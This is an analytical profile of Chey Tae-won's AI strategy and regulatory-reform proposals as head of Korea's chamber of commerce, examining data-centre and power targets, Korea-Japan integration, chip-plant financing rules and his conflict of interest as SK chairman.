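# Chey Tae-won's case for Korean AI strategy and regulatory reform as head of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry

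## Chey Tae-won, the business chamber he leads and Korea's AI policy

Chey Tae-won (born 1960) is a South Korean businessman who has chaired SK Group, now the country's second-largest conglomerate, since 1998. Since March 2021 he has also chaired the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry (KCCI), the country's oldest business association. He wants Korea to build AI data centres and put AI into its factories, and he wants the state to help finance that work and loosen rules that he thinks hold companies back. SK makes memory chips for AI processors and is building a large AI data centre, so it stands to earn money from much of what he proposes.

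### The chamber

KCCI traces its history to a chamber of commerce that opened in Seoul in 1884. A 1952 law gave it statutory status, and the industry minister oversees it, which sets it apart from ordinary lobby groups. Its 73 regional chambers bring together more than 180,000 businesses. They range from small firms to the largest groups and cover all sectors and nationalities, according to Chey's speaker profile at Tokyo Forum (2021).

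The chamber relies on persuasion, through research, policy proposals and regular access to ministers, because it cannot pass or block rules. *SK chief wins 2nd term as KCCI chair* reports that when regional chamber leaders gave Chey a second term in 2024, he promised more policy proposals and said KCCI would use big data to gather members' opinions. The chamber's best-known gathering is the Jeju Forum, which has met since 1974. *Chey Tae-won: Pooling Small Efforts Will Be the Force That Changes Society* (Hong, 2026) calls it the country's largest business forum. The 49th forum ran for four days in July 2026. Prime Minister Han Seong-sook and a vice minister of industry attended the chamber's festival on business and social problems that September.

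KCCI's research has had one serious public failure under Chey. In February 2026 the chamber apologised for a press release that blamed inheritance tax for the departure of 2,400 wealthy Koreans in a year, after President Lee Jae-myung called it "deliberate fake news", according to Asia Economy's *Lee Denounces "Enemy of Democracy"... KCCI Officially Apologizes for Citing Flawed Statistics*. Financial News (2026) pointed out that the number came from a British migration consultancy whose report did not give inheritance tax as the reason for leaving. Asia Economy also reported that the head of the tax service rebutted the claim with data from a full survey of emigrants, in which, on average, only 139 a year had assets of 1 billion won or more. Chey ordered the chamber to prevent a repeat, but its figures on the harm done by a tax or a regulation still need to be traced to their source before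 anyone relies on them.

Foreign readers often confuse KCCI with the Federation of Korean Industries, which some English-language reports call the Korea Economic Association. The federation is a voluntary association that has traditionally represented the big conglomerates. The four largest, Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and LG, left over its part in the influence-peddling scandal that brought down President Park Geun-hye. They rejoined in August 2023 after nearly six years away, when its new head, Ryu Jin, promised to "clean up the dark past", according to *New FKI chief vows to ensure transparency to 'clean up dark past'* (2023). But in July 2026 Ryu was still hoping to bring the four groups' heads back onto the federation's board before his term ended, according to Asia Economy's *Ryu Jin, KEA Chairman, Says "No Sale of Poongsan Defense* (2026).

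KCCI gained standing while the federation was weak, and Chey's arrival was part of that. In *The Spirit of 'Serving the Nation through Business' Continues*, Hwang noted in February 2021 that Chey was the first head of a top-four conglomerate to lead the Seoul chamber, a post whose holder in practice also becomes chair of KCCI. It is slightly odd that an organisation representing shopkeepers and parts suppliers as well as exporters has the head of one of the country's largest companies as its public voice.

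Chey's second three-year term as KCCI chair ends in March 2027, a month after his term at the Seoul chamber, according to Asia Economy's *March 29 Seoul Chamber of Commerce Board Meeting... Seoul Chamber President Reappointment*. When a reporter asked him on 21 September 2026 how it felt to host the chamber's festival for the last time as chairman, he laughed and agreed that it was the last. Kwon (2026), who recorded the exchange in *The 'Social Value Experiment' That Chey Tae-won Started*, names no successor. The next chair will inherit most of Chey's AI proposals unfinished, while Chey will remain at SK, which has investments that depend on the outcome.

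### What SK stands to gain

SK's interest in AI begins with the high-bandwidth memory made by its chipmaker, SK hynix. An AI processor spends much of its time moving data in and out, and it can work only as fast as its memory supplies that data. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips close to the processor and sends it data through a very wide connection. Every new data centre full of AI processors adds to demand for these chips, whoever owns it.

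Chey now wants the group to earn from the later stages as well. Speaking for SK at a seminar for its chief executives in November 2026, he told them to "redefine ourselves as AI companies" and to move beyond chips, infrastructure and energy into AI models and services. Ko (2026), in *SK chairman calls for AI expansion beyond chips into models, services*, describes the plan as a flywheel. SK's chips would support its data centres, the data centres would create demand for electricity and AI services, and wider use of those services would justify more data centres and better chips. Under this plan, a public policy that speeds up any part of the cycle also helps SK in the others.

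The clearest case is the data centre that SK is building in Ulsan, an industrial city in the southeast, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. The two companies signed a 15-year partnership in June 2025. SK Group (2025) listed seven affiliates involved in the project, including SK Telecom, SK hynix and SK Gas. SK builds the centre and runs its outer infrastructure, while AWS installs its AI computing service inside. Another affiliate, SK Multi Utility, will generate the power from gas that SK Gas supplies, according to *SK Group breaks ground on AI-only data center in Ulsan*. SK, which has a reason to make the figures large, projects 78,000 jobs and 25 trillion won in economic benefits over 30 years.

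Chey announced an investment of 7 trillion won (about $5.1 billion) in the AI data centre at its groundbreaking ceremony on 20 June 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK Group, AWS join hands to build $5.13 billion AI data center* (2025). The money was to pay for 60,000 graphics processors and the capacity to draw 103 megawatts of electric power. *SK Group teams up with AWS* reported that about $4 billion of the investment would come from AWS. According to KED Global, the centre was scheduled to reach 41 megawatts by November 2027 and the full 103 by February 2029, with an eventual aim of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts).

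By September 2026 the plan had grown almost ninefold, with Chey putting the capacity under construction at nearly 900 megawatts. The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026) gives that figure alongside the old estimate of 7 trillion won and an opening in the second half of 2027. But the 7 trillion won was for the 103 megawatts planned in 2025, and SK has not published a price for the larger plan. At the 2025 rate of about 68 billion won per megawatt, 900 megawatts would cost some 61 trillion won. The actual cost could be well below or above that, depending on how many of the processors SK pays for and how many its customers bring. The 2025 schedule also had only the first 41 megawatts running in late 2027, so an opening that year may not mean that all 900 megawatts will be in service.

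Chey therefore has a conflict of interest. As chair of KCCI he advises the government on chips, data centres, finance and AI rules in the name of 180,000 businesses, while also chairing SK, a group that would sell the chips, run the data centres and supply their electricity. A tax break or quicker permit for data centres would benefit SK early and substantially. A small manufacturer in the same chamber might get cheaper computing some years later, or might have to compete with a data centre for capacity on the local grid. The overlap between KCCI and SK also extends beyond Chey. In August 2026 KCCI nominated as its full-time vice chairman Kim Jong Il, a former industry-ministry official who later handled external relations for SK hynix as a vice president. Jung (2026) reported in *Kim Jong Il, Former Director General for Emerging Trade Strategy and Policy* that members would vote on the nomination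 on 8 September.

But the same position gives him knowledge few officials have. He proposed the Ulsan project during a visit to the United States in June 2024 and met Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, three more times before the two sides agreed in March 2025. Several places in Northeast Asia wanted the investment, and he saw firsthand what a foreign cloud company requires of a site, what it will pay for and what makes it look elsewhere. He has also warned about the AI market. At SK's annual forum in Ulsan in September 2026, he said a bubble could form if the money going into AI failed to earn enough, though he concluded that this called for better business models rather than less building.

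Chey's experience deserves most weight on practical matters, such as how long a grid connection takes or why an investor chose one country over another. It deserves less weight on who should pay, because SK's interests can differ from the public's. It also helps to know whether he is speaking for SK or the chamber. Korean newspapers often print both titles beside his name, so the occasion is usually a better guide. SK hosts the Ulsan Forum, and the chamber hosts the Jeju Forum.

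### The government he addresses

President Lee has made it a national goal for Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, behind the United States and China. The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which began work on 8 September 2025, plans how to reach that goal. In February 2026 it published the *Korea AI Action Plan* (2026), which contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations. Each recommendation has a responsible ministry and a deadline. The science ministry is responsible for 121 recommendations, and more than four-fifths of all 326 were due by the end of 2026.

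Much of the plan deals with issues Chey also raises. Under it, the science ministry is to acquire at least 50,000 advanced graphics processors by the end of 2028 and work out tax incentives for private investment in AI data centres. Power-grid assessments would vary by region to draw data centres away from the capital. The plan also aims for Korea to lead the world by 2030 in manufacturing and in physical AI, meaning AI that runs robots and other machines. Regulatory reform is one of its 12 policy areas. Chey is thus pressing a government that already agrees with him on the general direction. The remaining disputes are over how fast to go, how much public money to spend, how much risk to accept, and which protections to relax, including those in the AI Basic Act, the general AI law in force since January 2026.

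The council has recently turned from planning to delivery. Ha Jung-woo, previously the president's senior secretary for AI, became its standing vice chair on 30 August 2026. At his first press briefing the next day, he said the council now had to produce "results that people can actually feel" (Jie, 2026, *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*). His three priorities were pooling national resources to reach the top three, speeding up the use of AI in industry and public services, and widening public access to it.

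Other business groups besides KCCI also have access to AI policy officials. In November 2026 Ha met the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea, which had set up its own AI council in July. *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (Lee, 2026) lists Amazon Web Services, SK's partner in Ulsan, among the companies present, so it has its own access to the same officials. Chey also has access to legislators as co-chair of a National Assembly committee.

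The largest part of the government's programme is three "megaprojects" in semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, which Lee announced on 29 June 2026. Lee said he would oversee them personally through a dedicated team in his office. The projects are also a form of regional policy. The main new chip plants are to be built in the southwest, around Gwangju and the Jeolla provinces, and become the country's second major chipmaking centre after the cluster at Yongin, near Seoul.

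Published totals for the megaprojects differ widely. Park (2026), in *2,500 Trillion Won for AI and Semiconductors*, put the total at about 2,500 trillion won, including some 1,100 trillion for chips and 1,000 trillion for data centres. South China Morning Post's *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026) gave a total less than a third as large. The two totals most likely differ in scope. According to Yeo, Son and Lee (2026), in *Turning Point for Korea's Great Leap*, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix are to invest 800 trillion won in the southwest, which is roughly US$576 billion. Both totals are for plans that stretch over many years, and companies rather than the state have to provide a large part of the money.

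SK is therefore a main participant in the government's flagship programme as well as an adviser on it. At the launch, President Lee posed for photographers holding hands with Chey on one side and Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, on the other. Opposition politicians accused the president of chasing approval ratings with the investment drive. He replied that the projects were for the country's future, according to The Korea Times' *Lee says mega development projects are for future, not approval ratings* (2026). The southwestern chip plants need SK's and Samsung's money as well as land, water, electricity and permits that public bodies control, so the government and the companies depend on each other. On 10 August the president told his ministers to start the projects as early as possible, partly through deregulation, The Korea Times reported in *Lee urges earliest possible implementation of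 AI-related investment projects* (2026).

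## What he wants Korea to build: factory AI, data centres, talent and a joint market with Japan

In January 2025, speaking as head of KCCI, Chey said Korea should choose where to compete in AI and put manufacturing first. By the end of 2026 he was also asking for tens of gigawatts of data centres, an AI agent for every citizen, redesigned universities and an economic bloc with Japan.

### Factory AI and the data to train it

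Korea depends heavily on manufacturing, so in January 2025 Chey proposed applying AI there first. He warned that falling behind rival economies in factory AI could endanger the whole sector, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea needs selective AI strategy, SK Group's Chey says*. Factory AI learns from data such as machine vibrations or pictures of faulty parts, and helps run or improve production. In November 2026, Chey gave students at Seoul National University an example from chipmaking, where the first stage alone takes 600 to 700 steps. He said an AI simulation could predict the result before the last step and find better settings, according to Kwon (2026), in *2,100 Trillion Won Investment: Even I Wondered if It Was Normal*.

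By July 2025 he sounded more worried. At a press conference during KCCI's summer forum in Gyeongju, he said Korean manufacturing had entered a "lost decade" and that much of it would disappear within ten years unless AI revived it. He said China had once bought Korean goods but now competed with almost all of them, and that Korean companies had let their plants age because they were still making money. Financial News' *Korean Manufacturing Faces 'Lost Decade'... 'AI' is Essential to Avoid Massive Exit* (2025) also quotes him as saying there was "no choice but to pin our hopes on AI".

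The next day he explained why Korea could not do this alone. Manufacturing AI needs good data, which he called its "food". Korea has plenty, he said, but China has far more and could therefore train its systems faster. He argued in Asia Business Daily's *To Compete With Chinese AI, We Must Share Data With Japan* that Japan's factories produce different data from Korea's, so the two countries could build better AI by pooling it.

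More data usually helps, but only if it describes the same things in comparable ways, and factories seldom record their work to a common standard. The companies that own the data are also rivals. A carmaker or battery company that hands over its process data may reveal how many of its products fail and how it fixed the problem. Federated learning is a partial answer, in which each company trains a shared model on its own premises and passes on only the changes to the model. The companies would still have to agree on who owns the resulting model.

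Chey has also pressed Korean companies to use their own data, which requires no foreign partner. He told KCCI's Jeju Forum in July 2026 that AI is still "a four-year-old child", and that if a company waits for it to grow up, competitors will have taught theirs more. He compared AI to electricity, saying that the factories that gained most from electricity were those that rebuilt the whole production line around it (Park, 2026, *AI Is Still a Four-Year-Old Child*).

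Kim Cheon-gu, a researcher at KCCI's research institute, said wide adoption of AI would raise Korea's potential growth rate by 0.66 percentage points between 2024 and 2040, according to Asia Business Daily's *Selection and Concentration in Investment, Development of Specialized Talent* (2025). If that is an annual average, the economy would be about 11% larger by 2040 than it otherwise would be. The estimate is the chamber's own and assumes that companies actively adopt AI.

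### Data centres and the electricity to run them

Kim presented that figure on 5 December 2025 at a seminar that KCCI held with the Bank of Korea, the central bank. In a discussion there with the bank's governor, Rhee Chang-yong, Chey set a much larger target, saying Korea needed 20 gigawatts of AI data centres within seven years. At about 70 trillion won per gigawatt, this would cost 1,400 trillion won. Asia Economy reported that the two men agreed Korea should invest in infrastructure and support startups.

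It is hard to call 20 gigawatts a selective strategy. Factory AI would use some of that computing power, but Chey now also saw AI as an export. On 28 April 2026, he told legislators at a seminar of the Korea-China Parliamentary Alliance that Korea's data centres had a total capacity of about 1 gigawatt, less than 5% of it usable for AI. Korean companies therefore had to rent computing power abroad, he said, which made their AI services too expensive to compete or export. He wanted at least 10 to 30 gigawatts, and pointed out that Korea had built its heavy industry and broadband network by investing in infrastructure ahead of demand (Ryu, 2026, *No AI Power Without AI Infrastructure*).

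Chey told legislators that one gigawatt of AI data centres costs about $50 billion and that Korea's spare generating capacity could run another 50 gigawatts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Special Lecture at Korea-China Parliamentary Alliance Policy Seminar* (2026). At that price, building all 50 gigawatts would cost $2.5 trillion, about 1.25 times Korea's annual GDP of roughly $2 trillion.

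| Capacity | Where the figure comes from | Cost at $50 billion per gigawatt | Share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | Chey's minimum, April 2026 | $0.5 trillion | 25% |
| 20 GW | His seven-year target, December 2025 | $1 trillion | 50% |
| 30 GW | His upper figure, April 2026 | $1.5 trillion | 75% |
| 50 GW | His estimate of spare power | $2.5 trillion | 125% |

Chey used the 50-gigawatt figure to argue that Korea has enough power stations, not to propose building that much. His 20-gigawatt target would still cost 200 trillion won a year for seven years, between 7% and 8% of GDP. In his November lecture he put AI investment at 3.8% of GDP, against about 1% for earlier infrastructure such as power grids and motorways, so his Korean target is about twice the level he already considered extraordinary. Much of the money would also go on imported processors, which need replacing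 far sooner than motorways do.

The estimate of spare power is too generous. A power reserve is the gap between what a country's plants can supply and its peak demand. Grid operators keep one because reactors shut down unexpectedly, other plants close for repairs and heatwaves push up demand. AI data centres run day and night, so they would be drawing on the reserve when operators need it. If they took all of it, the next breakdown at a large plant could cause blackouts.

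Chey's figure of 50 spare gigawatts also does not fit well with his claim that Korea had a reserve margin of over 30%. Korean demand peaks at around 100 gigawatts, so 30% would be nearer to 30 gigawatts than 50. The 50-gigawatt figure probably counts every plant at its full rating, including solar panels that produce nothing after dark. Chey said that a 1-gigawatt data centre needs 1.2 to 1.3 gigawatts of supply to run reliably. At that ratio, even 50 spare gigawatts would support only about 40 gigawatts of data centres.

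In an independent forecast, Park Wooyoung of the Korea Energy Economics Institute estimated that the government's three megaprojects would add 38.4 gigawatts of demand, including 18.4 gigawatts from AI data centres by 2035. The projects would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year, equal to 40–50% of the electricity Korea generated in 2025. Park concluded that Korea would need new nuclear and renewable plants, according to Asia Business Daily's *Power Demand Surges by 38GW for AI and Semiconductors*. This suggests that existing plants do not have 50 gigawatts to spare.

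Transmission is the tighter limit, as Chey himself acknowledged. In the English report of his lecture, he blames "low transmission efficiency", but Korea loses only a few per cent of its electricity in the wires, and the main problem is a shortage of lines. Large power stations are on the east coast and many solar farms are in the southwest, while much of the demand is around Seoul. When the lines between them are full, extra generating capacity can't supply new data centres. Companies can build a data centre in two or three years, but a new high-voltage line can take a decade, partly because people along the route object.

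Chey's answer is to use electricity near the plants that generate it. In February 2026 he proposed building data centres and power plants together (Financial News, *From Trump–Chey Tae-won 'data center + power plant' push*, 2026), and SK is doing this with gas in Ulsan. This is a sensible way around the shortage of lines, but it weakens his argument about spare capacity, because a data centre with its own power plant does not use the reserve.

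On 29 June 2026 Chey announced that SK would build 15 gigawatts of AI data centres in stages, three-quarters of the total he had called for nationwide six months earlier. SK Telecom would lead the work, at a cost of about 1,000 trillion won, and SK hynix would spend another 1,100 trillion won on chips, according to Jeon (2026), in *SK Chairman Chey Tae-won: "We Will Become an AI Exporter"*.

His public confidence in these sums has varied. In San Francisco in July he called the country's investment plans, which he put at more than $3 trillion, "quite realistic ideas, grounded in reality" (Choi, 2026, *SK Chairman Chey Tae-won Says "$3 Trillion Investment May Sound Unfamiliar*). In November he told the Seoul students that he had wondered, while announcing SK's share, whether the plan was normal. He still thought Korea had to "bet" on this scale to keep up with the United States and China, but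 Kwon reports that he regarded the returns as unproven and worried that a weaker economy could slow the spending. The November version is more persuasive, and it suggests that the state should support the plan in stages, as customers appear, rather than treat 20 or 30 gigawatts as a fixed need.

### Speed, scale and safety

At the April seminar Chey also offered "speed, scale and safety" as a formula for success in AI. English reports mistakenly give the third word as "security". Ryu prints the Korean word *anjeon* (safety) and adds the English word "safety" in Korean letters. Korean has different words for computer security (*boan*) and national security (*anbo*). The mistake seems to come from Asia Business Daily, whose English version used AI translation. When Chey repeated the formula in a lecture broadcast by KBS on 28 May, Financial News' *Who Will Survive in the AI Era?* (2026) correctly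 reported it in English as "Speed, Scale and Safety".

He used "speed" to mean launching a product before it is complete to attract users, and "scale" to mean reaching at least the minimum size needed to compete. His model was Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI processors. It gave programmers free software for its chips long before AI became a large business, and many of them stayed with Nvidia.

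Chey has said much less about safety. In the KBS lecture he wanted experts to have autonomy rather than wait for a perfect system, and in San Francisco he called for strong AI governance. Neither remark covers who should test an unfinished product or what should stop its launch. Those decisions matter most when speed is the priority, particularly in education, public administration and healthcare, where he wants Korea to try AI agents early.

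On 24 July 2026, at the San Francisco AI Summit, Chey said every Korean should have at least one AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user, such as making a booking or filling in a form. He said this would make Korea a global testbed, where foreign and Korean companies could try new products on a whole population. He added that AI cost too much and that Korea could help lower the price by making more memory chips and building more data centres, according to Asia Business Daily's *Every Citizen Should Have an AI Agent... Making Korea an AI-Native Nation*.

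The proposal has some appeal as a way to spread the benefits of AI. Chey expects the gap between people who use agents and people who do not to widen before it narrows, and universal access would limit that. It would also create a permanent market for the chips and computing that SK sells. Lee Jun-seok, a legislator from the small Reform Party, argued in October 2026 that the government should organise its own data so that AI can use it, rather than hand out free chatbots. His office did this with 2.8 million public procurement orders and found signs of misuse involving 562.8 billion won, including 60,000-won power strips that suppliers had sold to public bodies for 200,000 won (Nam (2026), in *[ROUNDTABLE] Korea needs AI-ready ontology, should not end with developing models*). A target of one agent per person would measure how many people have the tool, but not whether it produces results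 like these.

### Training people and keeping them

Chey's first proposal on talent, made to President Lee in June 2025, was that universities make AI a compulsory subject. The president replied that schools should teach it too. By 2026 Chey doubted that new courses would be enough. In the KBS lecture he predicted that AI would take over the kind of learning that prepares students for tests. He said schools should instead develop four "muscles": thinking, adapting, empathy and physical skill. He expected that generalists who could redesign organisations would do better than specialists.

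He took this further on 21 November 2026, speaking as chairman of SK at Tokyo Forum, which the Chey Institute for Advanced Studies hosts with the University of Tokyo. He said small changes to the curriculum would not be enough and called for "AI-native" universities with a new design and new forms of governance. He also proposed that Korean and Japanese universities and companies train people together, with internships and jobs in both countries. He cited AIGEN as an example of SK's own work. It is a two-year, non-degree programme that began in October 2026, in which participants solve problems in teams. Nam (2026) reported the speech in *SK chair urges Korea-Japan joint AI talent development program*. AIGEN is too new for anyone to know whether its graduates find better work than people with ordinary degrees.

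The evidence on emigration suggests that training alone will not keep AI specialists in Korea. Oh Sam-il, who heads employment research at the Bank of Korea, told the December 2025 seminar that Korean workers with AI skills earned only 6% more than others in 2024, a much smaller premium than in major advanced economies. Asia Business Daily reports that Oh said weak performance pay was one reason AI specialists leave the country. If so, better training could give foreign employers more Koreans to recruit. SK and other large companies could pay more for AI skills without any change in the law.

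The joint programme with Japan might even add to the outflow. The only recruitment measure that KCCI and its Japanese counterpart have since proposed would expand the internships and job fairs that Japanese companies offer to Korean students. This would benefit the students, but relieving Korea's own shortage would also require bringing in foreign specialists, who probably care more about pay, visas and schools for their children than about the design of a university.

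When a KBS audience member asked about the many top students who choose medicine over engineering, Chey said schools and society should do more to show that engineering was just as attractive. He also expected advanced AI to help Korea fight back against China by making knowledge easier to share. But doctors' pay and job security also draw students to medicine, and China would have the same AI.

### Whether Korea needs its own leading models

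Ha Jung-woo, who runs the presidential AI council from day to day, puts more weight than Chey on AI models made in Korea. In June 2026 the United States placed an export control on Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Ha said at the end of August that such controls could return at any time and that unequal access to the best models could weaken whole countries. He argued that Korea therefore had to keep the ability to build frontier models, those near the best in the world (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). On 1 October he rejected calls to slow AI development and proposed building frontier models while strengthening checks on them faster (Park, 2026, *National AI Strategy Committee: "No Slowing Down on AI"*).

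Chey does not oppose Korean models. In October 2025 he told a summit of Asia-Pacific business leaders that they "might not always match the cutting edge of big tech", but that other countries could follow Korea's example if the models were cheap and efficient (The Korea Times, 2025). He and Ha both want data centres sooner, and Ha has promised to speed up their approval. They mainly disagree about how good a Korean model has to be. Chey would accept a useful and affordable one, whereas Ha wants one that could replace the best American model if Washington cut off access.

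Ahn Cheol-soo, an opposition legislator who made his name in antivirus software, thinks Korea lacks the people and money to compete directly with the United States and China. In Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*, he recommended building Korean services on foreign and open-source models, as earlier Korean companies did with Microsoft's operating systems. Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, accepts that Korean models may lag behind but wants them for national security, chip design and cyber defence. At the October roundtable, he said Samsung uses American models but also uses its own small model, Gauss, to keep chip designs from leaking.

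Lim's position seems the most practical. A factory can often predict machine faults with a cheaper model, and an open-source model that a company has already downloaded keeps working after an export ban. Defending a power grid against attackers who have the strongest AI is harder, and Ha's worry is justified there. But the government's national model project, meant to produce such systems, faces doubts about how it tests its models, who will use them and whether they can compete. Ha himself asked for a review of whether the project was still viable.

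A Korean frontier model would not make the country independent either, because it would still train on American-designed processors, which Washington could also restrict. Chey's emphasis on memory offers some protection against this, since American companies need Korean memory about as badly as Korea needs their processors. He told legislators that countries should make use of the bottlenecks in AI.

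The gap between the two men had narrowed by November 2026. Chey was telling SK's chief executives to expand into models and services, and he said in his Seoul lecture that Korea should become an exporter of intelligence, according to *AI Revolution Needs New Economic Solutions* (Kang, 2026). A country that exports only computing power earns money from its electricity and buildings, and the model's owner keeps much of the rest.

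### Economic integration with Japan

Chey's Japan proposal has grown alongside his AI plans. In July 2025 he suggested that Korea and Japan form a community like the European Union, and in April 2026 he told legislators that cooperation was no longer enough and the two countries should integrate their economies. Their combined GDP would be about $6 trillion, which he thinks would give them more bargaining power with the United States and China. By August the practical measures he proposed included combining Korean chipmaking with Japanese materials and equipment, buying liquefied natural gas together and recognising each other's technical standards, according to *Tying Korea and Japan Into a $6 Trillion Economic Bloc* (Lee, 2026).

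The $6 trillion is the sum of the two existing economies and doesn't measure how much integration would add. *Chey Tae-won Proposes "$1 Trillion Synergy" for Korea and Japan* (Jeon, 2026) reports that in early November Chey put the possible gain at more than $1 trillion. That would be a sixth of the two countries' combined output, which is a remarkable amount for rich countries that already trade heavily with each other. The case for buying gas jointly is clearer, since both countries are among the world's largest importers and could bargain for better prices without a treaty.

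He has also suggested connecting the Korean and Japanese power grids. Korea's grid isn't connected to any other country's, so a cable would let Korea sell surplus electricity and buy more in an emergency. But a typical undersea cable carries only one or two gigawatts, far less than the 10 to 30 that Chey wants for data centres. Japan and Korea also share a time zone and have similar summers, so both would often be short of power on the same hot evenings.

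A full union faces much larger obstacles. The EU's members charge a common tariff on goods from outside, and Korea and Japan would have to rework their trade agreements with other countries to do the same. They began talks on an ordinary free-trade agreement in 2003 and abandoned them a year later. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports to Korea of three materials that chipmakers need, and the two governments took until 2023 to repair the damage. Chey could fairly reply that closer ties would make such a dispute more harmful to both sides and so less likely. Politicians would still have to defend the arrangement to voters the next time the two countries argued over wartime history.

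The law is also an obstacle to the proposal that matters most for AI. Korea restricts the transfer abroad of "national core technologies", which include advanced chipmaking and batteries, so the factory data most useful to a shared model may be the hardest to send to Japan. A pilot in a less sensitive industry, with a few willing companies from each country, would test the idea without waiting for an economic union.

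Chey has made more progress on smaller matters. On 3 November 2026 he asked the heads of the Korean and Japanese parliamentary friendship leagues for support. Ten days later, *Let's Draw Up 3-, 5- and 10-Year Plans for Korea-Japan Economic Solidarity* (Jeon, 2026) reported his call for a timetable. On 30 November the leagues adopted a special resolution on economic cooperation, the first they had passed at the request of business since their founding in 1972. *Both Parliaments Respond to Chey Tae-won's Proposal for Korea-Japan Economic Solidarity* (Park, 2026) lists the four tasks the two chambers of commerce submitted: easier border crossings, digital payments that work in both countries, more recruitment and exchange of workers, and mutual support for startups. The resolution binds neither government, and none of the four tasks covers factory data, electricity or tariffs.

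## Public money and financing rules for chips and data centres

A new memory-chip plant can cost about 20 trillion won, and SK plans to build many of them. Since late 2025 Chey, mostly as head of KCCI, has pressed the state to make such projects easier to finance. Some of the measures under discussion, such as tax credits, cost taxpayers money directly. The biggest argument has been over whether company law should let outside investors own part of a chip plant.

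### What he and the chamber have asked for

On 19 November 2025, speaking for KCCI, Chey told leaders of the opposition People Power Party that companies abroad no longer paid for their largest investments alone, but set up funds and brought in outside capital. He wanted Korean rules to allow the same. He also said that every country was now using unprecedented measures to support its own companies, according to Financial News' *For Large-Scale Investments to Proceed Smoothly* (2025).

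SK hynix made similar requests for itself. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told President Lee on 10 December that investment on this scale was difficult for one company and asked for help with electricity and water, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kwak Nojung*. Two weeks later the company said that the expected cost of its chip cluster at Yongin had risen from 120 trillion won in 2019 to 600 trillion (Gülen, 2025). It also compared a 7.5-trillion-won cleanroom planned at Yongin in 2019 with the M15X plant, which cost about 20 trillion in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *SK hynix urges government to ease fair trade regulations*. The cleanroom and M15X are different projects, and a larger plan at Yongin may explain part of the increase in the cluster's cost.

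By 1 July 2026, two days after the megaprojects launched, Chey was more concerned with delay. As KCCI chair, he told the new speaker of the National Assembly, Cho Jeong-sik, that companies found "we don't know when" harder to deal with than a refusal. Executives from 15 large groups then asked for simpler data-centre permits and for industrial parks that run on renewable power, according to Jeon Jun-gang's report of the meeting. These requests are the easiest to justify, because a chipmaker can borrow money but can't approve its own power line or decide how much water to take from a river.

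Chey is right that rival states subsidise chipmakers. The United States set aside $39 billion for chip-manufacturing grants in 2022, and SK hynix won up to $458 million of it for a $3.87 billion plant in Indiana. American investment tax credits for chip plants rose to 35% in 2026, while large companies in Korea get 20%. But the United States was trying to attract plants it did not have, whereas Korea already has the engineers and suppliers and may not need to match the American offer to keep its chipmakers at home.

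Korea's main aid to chipmakers is a tax credit that lets them subtract part of their spending on new equipment from their corporate tax. In February 2025 legislators raised the rate from 15% to 20% for large and medium-sized companies and from 25% to 30% for small ones, Asia Economy reported. With the increase, a large company building a 20-trillion-won plant would save an extra 1 trillion won if the whole cost qualified. The Asia Business Daily estimated the saving at about 500 billion won a year for SK hynix and 2 trillion for Samsung.

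The credit does not immediately help a company that owes no tax. Opposition legislator Park Sung-hoon therefore proposed in July 2026 that the state pay it out to loss-making companies in strategic technologies, according to HuffPost Korea. SK hynix does not need that now but would have welcomed the money in 2023, when it made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won.

The government's August 2026 tax plan went further, with a new credit for goods made in Korea, including semiconductors, and a multiplier of up to 1.5 on existing investment credits for projects in the regions, according to Samil PwC's *Tax News Flash* (2026). If the full multiplier applied to the chip plants planned for the southwest, their credit would rise from 20% to 30%. On 2 December the National Assembly passed a domestic production credit and added electric cars to it, Edaily reported.

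The government has also set up a National Growth Fund of 150 trillion won, half of it private money, to invest in advanced industries over five years. Manufacturers presented their plans for factory AI to the fund's supervisors in December 2025, according to the Financial Services Commission's *FSC and MOTIR seek ways to boost investment on AI transformation* (2025). The argument over company law came to include whether the fund should also invest in SK's chip plants.

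### Why outsiders cannot buy into a chip plant

Two sets of rules limit how SK can raise money. The older set, from 1982, separates industrial companies from financial ones to stop conglomerates from using savers' money to prop up their own businesses or buy others. As The Asia Business Daily's *AI Investment Spurs Separation Rule Relaxation Debate* explains, a group like SK therefore can't own a finance company or set up a fund that raises money from pension funds and other large investors.

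The other set of rules limits how a business group can own companies through other companies. SK Inc., the group's holding company, owns 31.5% of the investment company SK Square, which owns 20.07% of SK hynix. Because SK hynix is two levels below SK Inc., it must own 100% of any Korean subsidiary. The rule is meant to stop whoever controls the holding company from running a long chain of businesses with very little money in each. But it also prevents SK hynix from putting a new plant into a separate company and selling half of that company to investors.

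SK hynix could still borrow, spend its profits or issue new shares. Issuing shares is awkward because SK Square must keep at least 20% of SK hynix and holds only 0.07 percentage points more than that. If SK Square bought none of the new shares, SK hynix could increase its share count by only about 0.35% before the stake fell below 20%. SK Square could keep its percentage by buying a fifth of each issue, but it would need cash to do so.

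The government's solution was to lower the ownership requirement from 100% to 50% for advanced industries (The Korea Times, *Will new shareholding rule encourage conglomerates' investments?*, 2025). If SK hynix created a company to build a 20 trillion won plant without borrowing, it could put in 10 trillion won and raise the rest from other investors, instead of providing the full 20 trillion itself.

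| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest stake SK hynix may hold in the plant company | 100% | 50% |
| Money from SK hynix | 20 trillion won | 10 trillion won |
| Money from outside investors | none | 10 trillion won |
| SK Inc.'s indirect share (31.5% × 20.07% × SK hynix's stake) | 6.3% | 3.2% |

With the same 20 trillion won, SK hynix could now build two plants instead of one. Regulators worry because SK Inc. would still control the plant through the chain of companies, even though its economic share would have fallen to about 3% (last row).

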